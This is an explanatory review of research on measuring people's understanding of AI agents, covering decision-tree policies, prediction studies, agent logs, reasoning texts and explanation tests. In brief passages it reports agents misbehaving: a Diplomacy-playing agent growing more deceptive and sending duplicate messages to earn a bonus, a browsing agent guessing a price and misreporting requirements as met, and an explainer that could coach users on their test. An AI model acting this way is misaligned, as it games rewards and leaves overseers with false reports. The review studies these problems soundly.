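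The plans were only moderately reliable. Hirota and colleagues used one agent's displayed plans to forecast whether it would crash, and 65 of 96 forecasts were right, fewer than the 79 that would have been right if they had always forecast a safe landing. But the forecasts based on the plans predicted 15 of the 17 crashes, which may matter more to a user who has to decide when to take over. No users took part, so it is unknown whether they would read the plans correctly.

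A small tree's behavior can also be hard to predict from reading it. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined six tree policies that balanced a pole on a cart almost perfectly in ordinary tests. They proved all six safe for the first ten steps, but could not prove any safe for 200. Such a proof can fail even when a policy is safe, because the method overestimates where the cart and pole might go. However, they found actual runs in which two of the trees failed. One had a depth of only three, and therefore at most seven decision nodes. The other failed from just 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions.

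Pruning by visits can remove branches that prevent rare failures. A branch that prevents a failure in 12 out of 100 million runs would be among the least visited in the tree, and removing it would have almost no effect on the average reward. The pruned tree would have fewer leaves and pass the acceptance test, but it would be less safe.

Bastani and colleagues had a similar experience with a simplified version of Pong. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but verification showed that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They repaired the policy by adding a node at the top that led to a safer action in those cases, and then proved that it never lost. The repair made the tree larger, so the corrected policy would score as less interpretable than the faulty one if measured by node count.

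## Does a simpler architecture make an agent easier to understand?

Low counts of nodes or operations matter to users only if people understand agents with low counts better. This is natural to expect, since a person can check a short list of rules one by one but not a million weights. Kohler and colleagues also mention user studies in which some types of policy seemed more interpretable than others.

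Whether a simpler architecture makes an agent easier to understand depends on what users can see. Some users are given the policy itself, as a diagram or a list of rules, and can work through it, but others, including most robot owners, see only what the agent does.

### Working through a policy by hand

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a small neural network, and a decision list, which is a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action and every "no" leads to the next question. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five situations. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow".

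People finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and they rated both more highly (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). Silva and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct, so it's unclear whether people were also more accurate with the tree and the list.

The researchers had also made the network easier to use by reducing each weight to one of two values. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The experiment may therefore have understated the advantage of rules over a network whose weights haven't been simplified.

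But even the full network had only ten numbers. It had no hidden layer, so it calculated one weighted sum for each of the two possible actions, using four weights (one for each measurement of the cart and pole) and a constant. With so few numbers, the arithmetic seems to have put participants off more than the network's size. The experiment is evidence that people find yes-or-no questions easier to understand than weighted sums, but it didn't compare trees of different sizes, so it doesn't show that people understand a tree with ten nodes better than one with a hundred.

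Making a policy readable can also make it perform worse. During training, each node in these trees could combine several measurements and blend its two branches. Silva and colleagues then converted every node into a single yes-or-no comparison. The converted tree still balanced the pole almost perfectly, averaging 499.5 points to the network's 500. But on the spacecraft-landing task, the conversion cut the average reward from 97.9 to −88.

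### Trees with unnamed inputs

Two recent papers tested people on decision trees that imitate an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap*, a later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague, describes a study with 50 people. In both studies, participants received a tree and its input values, and worked out which action the tree would output. They did this four times and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

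One of the four questions in *ReShap*, for example, gives feature 2 as about 6,188, feature 4 as 765 and feature 12 as 6,893. Using the tree from Qian and Zhao's paper, a reader checks in turn whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, feature 4 is at most 2,305 and feature 2 is at most 6,695. All three are, so the tree outputs action 7. Someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could answer correctly without knowing whether the agent was chasing pills or running from a ghost. Both papers acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning.

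The question fits the tree in the earlier paper but not the one in *ReShap*, which begins by testing feature 13. None of the four questions gives a value for that feature. Participants may therefore have used the older tree, in which case their answers are not evidence about trees made by the newer method.

*ReShap* charts the participants' answers but does not state their accuracy in the text. Both studies tested only one tree, so even perfect scores would not show that simpler policies are easier to understand. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. To support this, they would have needed a comparison group, such as people who predicted the agent's actions after watching it play.

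Both papers credit the prediction task to Kohler and colleagues. The March 2025 paper they cite evaluates policies by computer and includes no test with people, so it doesn't validate the task.

It also matters whether people need to understand the original agent or the tree that imitates it. The participants predicted only the tree's actions. In the Atari game RoadRunner, one of Qian and Zhao's trees chose the same action as the agent it imitated in only 54.7% of states, although it scored slightly better. A person who traced this tree perfectly would mispredict the original agent almost half the time. This is a serious problem if the tree is meant to explain the agent, but not if the tree replaces it.

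### Inferring a rule from its results

The participants in these studies could see the policy. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested people who saw only results. Each of their 1,250 participants looked at a feed of political posts from Twitter/X that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, and tried to work out how it ranked them. They practised on pairs of posts with feedback, then predicted, without feedback, which post in each new pair the algorithm would rank higher.

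Popowski and colleagues' theory is that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions.

- **Available:** the concept behind the algorithm comes readily to mind. The number of likes does, because every post displays it. The share of odd digits in a post's like and view counts does not.
- **Compact:** the algorithm's behaviour forms a single idea. Ranking by writing quality meets this condition. An algorithm that favours good writing in posts with many likes and bad writing in posts with few does not.
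- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. People agree about which of two posts is newer, but they may disagree with a moderately accurate model about which is more "caring". (In AI research, "alignment" more often means that a system has the goals or values its designers want.)

The conditions are about how an algorithm's behaviour relates to what people know, and none of them involves the algorithm's size. A concept that is compact for a lawyer may therefore not be compact for someone who isn't a lawyer.

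People predicted 85% of rankings correctly when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. Guessing would give 50%, so the chance-corrected scores are 0.70 and 0.08. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all the conditions and at most 61.6% for the others.

In these results, simpler software was often harder to predict. Two of the predictable algorithms used ratings from GPT-4o, a large language model, of how well a post was written or how factual it seemed. One of the unpredictable ones ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. A programmer could write that rule in a line or two, and it is far simpler than a language model by any measure of size, but people predicted it with accuracy within 10 percentage points of guessing.

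Using a language model was not enough to make an algorithm predictable. GPT-4o also rated how much each post was about time, and people correctly predicted the resulting ranking in only slightly more than 60% of cases. Popowski and colleagues had classed time as a concept that wouldn't readily come to mind.

Participants struggled mainly to discover the rule. The researchers asked them to describe how the algorithm worked and compared their descriptions with the actual algorithm. People whose descriptions matched completely predicted 97.5% of rankings correctly, but only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched completely or closely. Of these, 125 had seen an algorithm that met all three conditions, which is about half of the roughly 250 people who saw such algorithms. (The paper gives 61%, which doesn't fit these numbers.) Only eight of the other thousand or so participants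 gave a complete or close match.

The comma rule is hard to guess but probably easy to use, because people who had been told it could have counted commas and got almost every answer right. The experiment is strong evidence that simple software can be hard to understand from the outside, but it doesn't show that a simple rule is hard to understand once people know it.

However, more information about how a system works isn't always better. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing people how a model worked could make the model harder to predict. They think the details gave people a less compact picture of it.

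### How far the three conditions explain the results

The 54% figure depends on which algorithms the researchers chose. They acknowledge that some were contrived, because few useful algorithms fail several conditions at once. They also made some algorithms fail the alignment condition by adding random noise to the rankings. Noise limits how well anyone can predict an algorithm, even someone who knows exactly how it works, so part of the drop in accuracy doesn't reflect poor understanding.

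The researchers judged for themselves which conditions each algorithm met, and treated each condition as simply met or unmet. Alignment is also very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Testing whether people apply a concept the same way an algorithm does requires comparing their rankings with the algorithm's, which is almost the same as the prediction test. Researchers could separate the two by telling one group the concept and measuring how often its members agree with the algorithm, while a second group tries to infer the concept from the feed.

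In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three conditions had a clear effect. Popowski and colleagues take this as evidence that all three are necessary. But the estimates for meeting only one or two conditions were imprecise, so meeting some of them could still help a little. The evidence is stronger for a broad difference between the two groups of algorithms, because every algorithm in one group was much more predictable than every algorithm in the other.

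### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many participants predicted well despite having a mistaken idea of the algorithm. When posts were ordered by likes, people often thought that replies, retweets or views counted too. This mistake did not make their predictions worse, because in every pair of test posts, the post with more likes also had more replies, retweets and views.

Eight per cent of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing in common with the real one. One person averaged 87% by favouring shorter posts, though the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two others had near-perfect scores for an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns, because they had noticed that posts 15 to 17 days old tended to rank lower.

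The result for writing quality shows that people could predict GPT-4o's ratings, but it is weaker evidence that they knew what it was rating. Ranking the same posts by how free they were of toxic language would have given the same answer as GPT-4o's ratings in 85% of pairs, so someone who thought the algorithm was pushing abusive posts down the feed could have scored about 85% without realising that it rated writing. Participants also gave unusually few completely correct descriptions of this algorithm, compared with the others that met all three conditions.

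A test could separate these ideas by including more posts that are polite but badly written, or well written but abusive. Just adding more posts like the original ones would not have separated them, because the same shortcuts would have worked on those too.

Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar numbers, 44% thought it used them. After making mistakes during practice, some participants added more factors to their theory. One ended up thinking that the order had "something to do with" views, retweets, dates and whether a post mentioned Trump or Biden. A theory like this is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify how the factors combine. Popowski and colleagues suspect that it can also make people overconfident.

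### From ranked posts to agents

The 25 algorithms rank posts. They are not agents, because they don't take a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, and they didn't change during the experiment. But the three conditions are about how an observer's ideas match a system's behaviour, so they could also apply to a robot.

The cleaning robot is probably easy to understand once it is trained, because its behaviour fits one familiar idea, which is to clean the floor, avoid the vases and leave. But in the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, people who read about an agent's next action chose "survive" as its goal too often, even though dying was also an option. Dying may not have seemed like something an agent would want.

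The high accuracy of people who found the right rule is less likely to carry over to agents. Knowing that a feed puts the newest posts first is enough to answer every question about it, but someone who knows that a robot's goal is to reach the exit may still mispredict its next move, because several routes may be equally good. We shouldn't expect people to predict an agent's next action with 97.5% accuracy, though they might come close when predicting which rooms it will clean. Someone watching a robot also sees only one action at a time, while Popowski's participants could compare many posts at once.

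*ReShap* includes an unintended example of a complex agent with very simple behaviour. The paper describes three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different learning algorithms but the same kind of neural network for processing the screen. One of them chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded steps. Its network was no easier to understand than the other agents' networks, but anyone who had watched its choices for a minute could have predicted the next one.

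An agent's behaviour can also become more predictable while its architecture stays the same. As the cleaning robot trains, its moves go from looking random to following a regular route, but its table stays the same size, so counting its parameters would not reveal the change.

### When the two kinds of measure agree

Suppose a designer copies a neural network into a decision tree so exactly that the two agents always act alike. People who only watch them have the same evidence about both, so they will predict both equally well on average, even if the tree has ten nodes and the network has a million weights. For these people, architecture matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. A very small policy may be capable only of simple behaviour, which would tend to make it more predictable, but the comma rule shows that a simple policy can still be hard to understand.

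Architecture-based measures are more likely to agree with tests of understanding when users read the policy itself than when they don't. The table compares the two situations for two of the ranking algorithms.

| What people have | Share of commas | Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm itself | Easy to apply by counting | Far too large to work through |
| Only the ranked posts | Close to guessing | About 80% correct or better |

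The simpler algorithm does better in the first row and worse in the second. The first row is a prediction, because Popowski and colleagues never showed anyone the algorithms. But the prediction follows from how the algorithms work, and the high scores of people who found the right rule support it.

Even readers benefit from a low count only if the inputs mean something to them, as the Ms. Pac-Man trees show, and they can do the operations easily, as the cart-and-pole experiment suggests. The count also has to match the question. For example, depth is relevant to tracing one decision, and total size to checking all of them.

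The best argument for simple architectures is that a reader can discover things the agent has not yet done. Silva and colleagues trained agents to control two drones that followed simulated wildfires. Their best readable tree earned an average reward of −36.4, much better than the neural network's −86.7. The tree showed that the drones checked how far away the fires were to the north and west, and ignored the commands to fly south and east. This worked because every fire in the simulation spread from southeast to northwest.

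A person who watched these drones could learn to predict them very well. They might notice that the drones never flew south, but they couldn't tell whether the drones were unable to or had no reason to. The tree shows that the drones were unable to, so if the wind turned and a fire started to spread southeast, they would not follow it. A viewer who didn't know this could still get full marks on a prediction test that used only ordinary fires.

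*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues for readable policies, because opaque ones make it harder to find and correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal. It also reports that people can edit its programs. An engineer who found the fault in the drones' tree could add branches for flying south and east, whereas a network has no obvious place to make that change.

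People can also miss faults when they read a policy. They have to think to ask what would happen if the wind changed, and some faults appear only after many steps. König and colleagues found a tree with at most seven decision nodes that could eventually drop the pole it was balancing, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. Computers can search for such failures, often more easily when the policy is small, so a small policy can make an agent safer even if its users don't understand it any better.

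The best argument for testing users is that it measures whether they understand a system in the ways they need to. A test can reveal that people can't tell what feature 12 means, or that they wrongly think likes matter. It can also show that people understand a complex system well enough for their purposes, which an architecture-based measure would miss. Most users of a language model will never read its weights, but they may still find some of its behaviour easy to predict.

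Users differ in how well they need to understand a system. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a feed that ranks posts by engagement and pushes inappropriate ones down. Someone who browses for entertainment needs to know little more than that, but someone who posts about past self-harm, hoping to reach others in recovery, needs to know exactly what the feed treats as inappropriate. The researchers acknowledge that their theory is about predicting behaviour, and that users often need to understand a system's internal workings to detect its errors.

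Tests of users can also cover hidden faults if they include situations where those faults would show. For the drones, researchers could train a small tree and a large one to behave almost identically in ordinary fires. Half the participants would receive one of the trees, and the other half would only watch videos of the drones. Everyone would then predict what the drones would do in an ordinary fire and in one that spread southeast. If a smaller tree is easier to understand, participants given the small tree should predict better than those given the large one, while those who watched videos should do about equally well whichever tree controlled the drones. None of these studies made that comparison.

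## How is users' understanding of language-model agents measured?

A drone that follows fires can fly in only a few directions, so a researcher can list them and ask people which it will take next. A language-model agent has too many possible actions to list. When someone asks it to plan a trip, it might run a search, build a spreadsheet or email a hotel, and even someone who understands it well couldn't predict the email's exact wording.

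Users also have far more behaviour to follow with language-model agents. *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, the announcement of a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, notes that commercial agents now work for hours or even days. They plan, use tools, recover from errors and coordinate with other agents. Benchmarks record whether they succeed, but not what they did or how. Unlike a cleaning robot, a language-model agent will also give a fluent reason for its actions whenever someone asks, but that may not be the real reason it acted.

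Mistaken beliefs about such agents can cause harm. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a programmer who keeps a list of files for version-control software to ignore. If the programmer wrongly thinks that a coding agent can't read those files either, they may send private data to another company. A researcher could test for this belief with a single question.

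Sanchez and colleagues also describe the different ways researchers study people's mental models, including interviews, think-aloud sessions, prediction tests, comprehension scales and drawings. The results are hard to compare because the methods are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is. At their workshop, planned for 2027, participants will try several methods on each other, with a coding agent as one of the subjects. The workshop will also publish its accepted papers. This workshop and the NeurIPS workshop are good places to look for new studies.

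### Checking an agent's work from its log

Most agents show their users a log of their steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can use such a log to find the agent's errors. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a description and screenshots of its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

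In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study tested three summaries of the log: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

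For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so they caught no more errors with the new one. They found errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

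The new display also made their confidence less informative. The table shows average confidence, from 1 to 7, when people accepted an answer.

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old display | 5.05 | 3.64 |
| New display | 4.71 | 4.82 |

People who accepted a wrong answer tended to have doubts with the old display, but with the new one they were about as sure as people who accepted a right answer. The checklist may have contributed to this confidence, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick.

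These numbers are small, and people could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. They could also catch an error this way without understanding anything about the agent. Error detection measures whether people can supervise an agent, which overlaps with understanding it but isn't the same.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result for a visual display of a coding agent's log. The study used ten logs from real sessions, with one multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong, or why. People answered faster and more accurately with the visual display than with the agent's ordinary log. However, people who were asked where the agent went wrong could infer that it had, whereas Magentic-UI's users had to judge whether there was an error.

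People may read less carefully outside the laboratory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they supervised agents by spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and readers naturally take this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of the text influence later parts.

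Researchers took reasoning that two models had written about simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the rewritten sentence had a different meaning, the original had depended on the removed sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions by picking which of four sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the chance-corrected accuracy is 0.05. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

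In one question, the model is working out how far a man runs in a week, and readers have to pick the earlier sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might pick the one that gives the length of a sprint. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because when it was removed, the model wrote about something else at that point. Removing a filler phrase can change the order in which a model mentions facts without changing its answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can't tell which sentences shape the text that follows, but weaker evidence that they misjudge why the model gave its final answer.

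Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also found long reasoning repetitive and overwhelming, and they lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people examined the reasoning less closely when they agreed with the model's answer, and that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. The aquarium task contained such an error. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed.

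### Predicting answers to related questions

A model's explanation of one answer should help people predict its other answers, and counterfactual simulatability measures whether it does. A person reads a model's answer to a question and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. Researchers score the prediction against the model's actual answer.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The reader should then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

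Following earlier work, Limpijankit and colleagues score explanations on precision and generality. Among the cases an explanation covers, precision is the share in which the reader's inference is correct, and generality is how varied the cases are. "All aquatic animals swim" covers more cases than "dolphins swim", but more of the model's answers could contradict it.

Nobody can predict a model's exact output when it writes open-ended text, so Limpijankit and colleagues split each of the model's explanations into separate points and checked how many of them the model followed in a new case. GPT-4 Turbo followed 81% to 89% of its points when it summarised news, but only 51% to 59% when it gave medical suggestions. These scores measure how consistently the model followed its explanations, which limits how well readers could predict its output. They don't measure how well readers would actually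 predict it, because the human participants only checked whether each point appeared and made no predictions themselves.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how well 28 volunteers could predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, once without GPT-4's explanation and once with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an explanation utility of 0.02, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

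Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but the gain was small, at two percentage points. Nobody guessed a second time without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of guessing again. Participants' written reasons suggest why the gain was small. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but it could mislead people when it contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. For example, one participant reasoned that the model would judge police officers to be in danger because the explanation had compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs.

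### The same test with language models as readers

Other researchers have run this test on a much larger scale by having language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each related question changed one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the answers with and without the first model's explanation. The score is

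normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This score has the same form as chance-corrected accuracy, but uses accuracy before the explanation in place of chance. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors, so the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

Mayne and colleagues treat this as a measure of faithfulness. To check that the explanations contained self-knowledge, they replaced each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 0.359 to 0.317 for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other families. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations don't. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access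 to the original model's workings, so most of the gain isn't evidence of faithfulness.

The averages also don't show that in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

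*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses odd behaviour that the researchers found by running models on large collections of prompts, many from real conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

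A language model then predicted whether edits like this one would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included that fact only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. No people took part, so someone who finds the transcript harder to follow might benefit more from the tools.

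### Hypotheses about an agent in training

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) studied an agent throughout its training and tested the results on people. The agent was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It earned rewards for gaining territory and a small bonus for each message it sent. Two training runs produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, far too much text for a person to read.

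Yan and colleagues used two methods to generate hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour changed. In the first, a different language model, Gemma 3, processed the records. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split Gemma 3's internal activity into features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as royal titles. The researchers looked for features that became more or less active during the agent's training, had a language model describe them, and grouped similar ones. One group suggested that the agent increasingly took on the persona of Napoleon. Because the features come from Gemma 3, they describe what the agent wrote and not how it worked inside.

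In the second method, one language model summarised the games and then summarised those summaries, and another used the result to propose hypotheses. These hypotheses tended to be broader, for example that the agent became more deceptive.

Three developers who had worked on the agent's training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each. They judged whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples, and whether it was helpful, meaning that they would want to explore it further. Language models then took a test in which they saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which came first, with and without a hypothesis. A similar test on 18 of the hypotheses was given to 32 people. Each person judged up to five pairs of excerpts without help, then the same pairs with a hypothesis.

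| Source of the hypotheses | Developers' average helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Significantly helped language models | Raised people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The hypotheses that developers found most helpful were the least useful for classifying behaviour. Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. On average, hypotheses from grouped features raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while those from summaries lowered it by about 16. People given the hypothesis that the agent had less trouble with its tools as training went on got every answer wrong.

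The developers and the test-takers were different people, so this doesn't show that anyone misjudged what would help them. The excerpts were also only 250 tokens long, and a claim about growing deception may help a developer who can read whole games without helping a test-taker judge two paragraphs. The results for single hypotheses are imprecise because 277 responses across 18 hypotheses and two conditions leave only about eight per hypothesis in each condition.

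The choice of excerpts also favoured the hypotheses. If the hypothesis was that some behaviour increased during training, the researchers picked a late excerpt that contained it and an early one at random. A reader who trusted the hypothesis could then often answer correctly by spotting the behaviour, even if it was just as common early in training. For the language models, choosing both excerpts at random made little difference to the average gain, but Yan and colleagues did not repeat the human test with random excerpts.

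The researchers also used the features to discover that the agent had started sending duplicate messages, which earned the bonus, and then writing duplicate diary entries too, which earned nothing.

### An explainer that adapts to its user

Everyone in these experiments who saw an explanation of a given case read the same text. Kim and colleagues instead propose "agentic interpretability", conversations in which the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and proactively teaches them about itself. A user who mentions that they have never studied string theory would get different explanations than a physicist would.

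Kim and colleagues suggest testing users on new examples after their conversation with a model. If a user has learned that the model rates flowery language highly, they should be able to predict which of several new responses it will rate highly. When no such test is possible, researchers can look for practical results, such as whether a chess player wins more games after learning a new concept from the model. Researchers can also test whether the user can improve the model's behavior, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people can sometimes do this without understanding the model.

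Scoring how well a model explains is harder than scoring how well a user understands. Each of the user's replies changes what the model explains next, so researchers can't give many people the same explanation and average the results. If one model's users score higher, its explanations may be better, or its users may have asked better questions.

A model that adapts its explanations to a user can also adapt them to the test of that user's understanding. If the conversation reveals what the test will cover, the model can coach the user on those answers. If the score depends on users' ratings, the model can learn which explanations users rate highly. Researchers could reduce coaching by writing the test in advance, keeping it from the model and including situations unlikely to come up in conversation. To find out whether adapting helps, they could give the model the user's own profile in one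 group and another person's profile in a second group.

Kim and colleagues give only hypothetical examples and report no experiments. They accept that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, and that a deceptive model could mislead the user it is teaching. They think methods that inspect the model's internals are better suited to safety-critical uses.

### Language models in place of people

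Kim and colleagues also suggest that language models could stand in for users while researchers develop these methods, which can save a great deal of time. The main experiment by Mayne and colleagues needed 1.26 million predictions (7,000 questions, 18 models, five predictors, with and without explanations). One person making a prediction every minute would need more than ten years of full-time work to finish them.

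How well language models replace people depends on the task. GPT-4 Turbo was nearly as good as another person at simple checks of which points of an explanation appeared in a text. Limpijankit and colleagues compared it with three people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree. On news summaries, the model's agreement with each person ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, and the people's agreement with one another from 0.35 to 0.71. The model did less well on medical suggestions, where its agreement with each person ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 among the people.

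Language models are poor substitutes for people who are trying to understand an agent. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would agree 50% of the time. Explanations improved the accuracy of one language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, but improved people's by only 2. The comparison isn't exact, because the models were tested on more questions and could decline to predict for lack of information, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Still, testing only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

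Language models and people also differed in the Diplomacy experiment, where nearly all the hypotheses from grouped features helped the models, but five of the 12 that people tried made them less accurate. A language model can also read a 50,000-token log without getting tired or bored, so it is a bad test of whether the log is too long for a person.

Studies on other subjects have found similar problems. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o playing a participant, and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating people accurately. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work in which simulated participants reproduced classic experimental results but were unrealistically accurate, and other work in which different models gave very different responses to the same study. Newer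 models may imitate people better, but a model that is better at predicting what an agent will do could also be less like the people it replaces, unless researchers tell it to make the mistakes people make and check that it does.

Researchers who only want to know which of two explanations is better can use language models in place of people if both would rank the explanations the same way, even if their individual answers differ. Hong and Roth's results for different types of question are discouraging even for this use. Explanations helped people most when the follow-up question included extra background facts, but on those questions they helped the stronger language model much less than the weaker one. For people, the differences between question types were only a few percentage points, so their order is uncertain. Researchers who plan to rely on models could first give a sample of the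 same explanations to people and check that both groups do better with the same ones.

*UnexpectedParrots* describes a more modest use, in which simulated participants try out a study before real people take it. The simulated participants don't need to understand an agent as a person would. For example, if they can answer a question correctly without the explanation, the researchers know to recheck that question before paying anyone to answer it.
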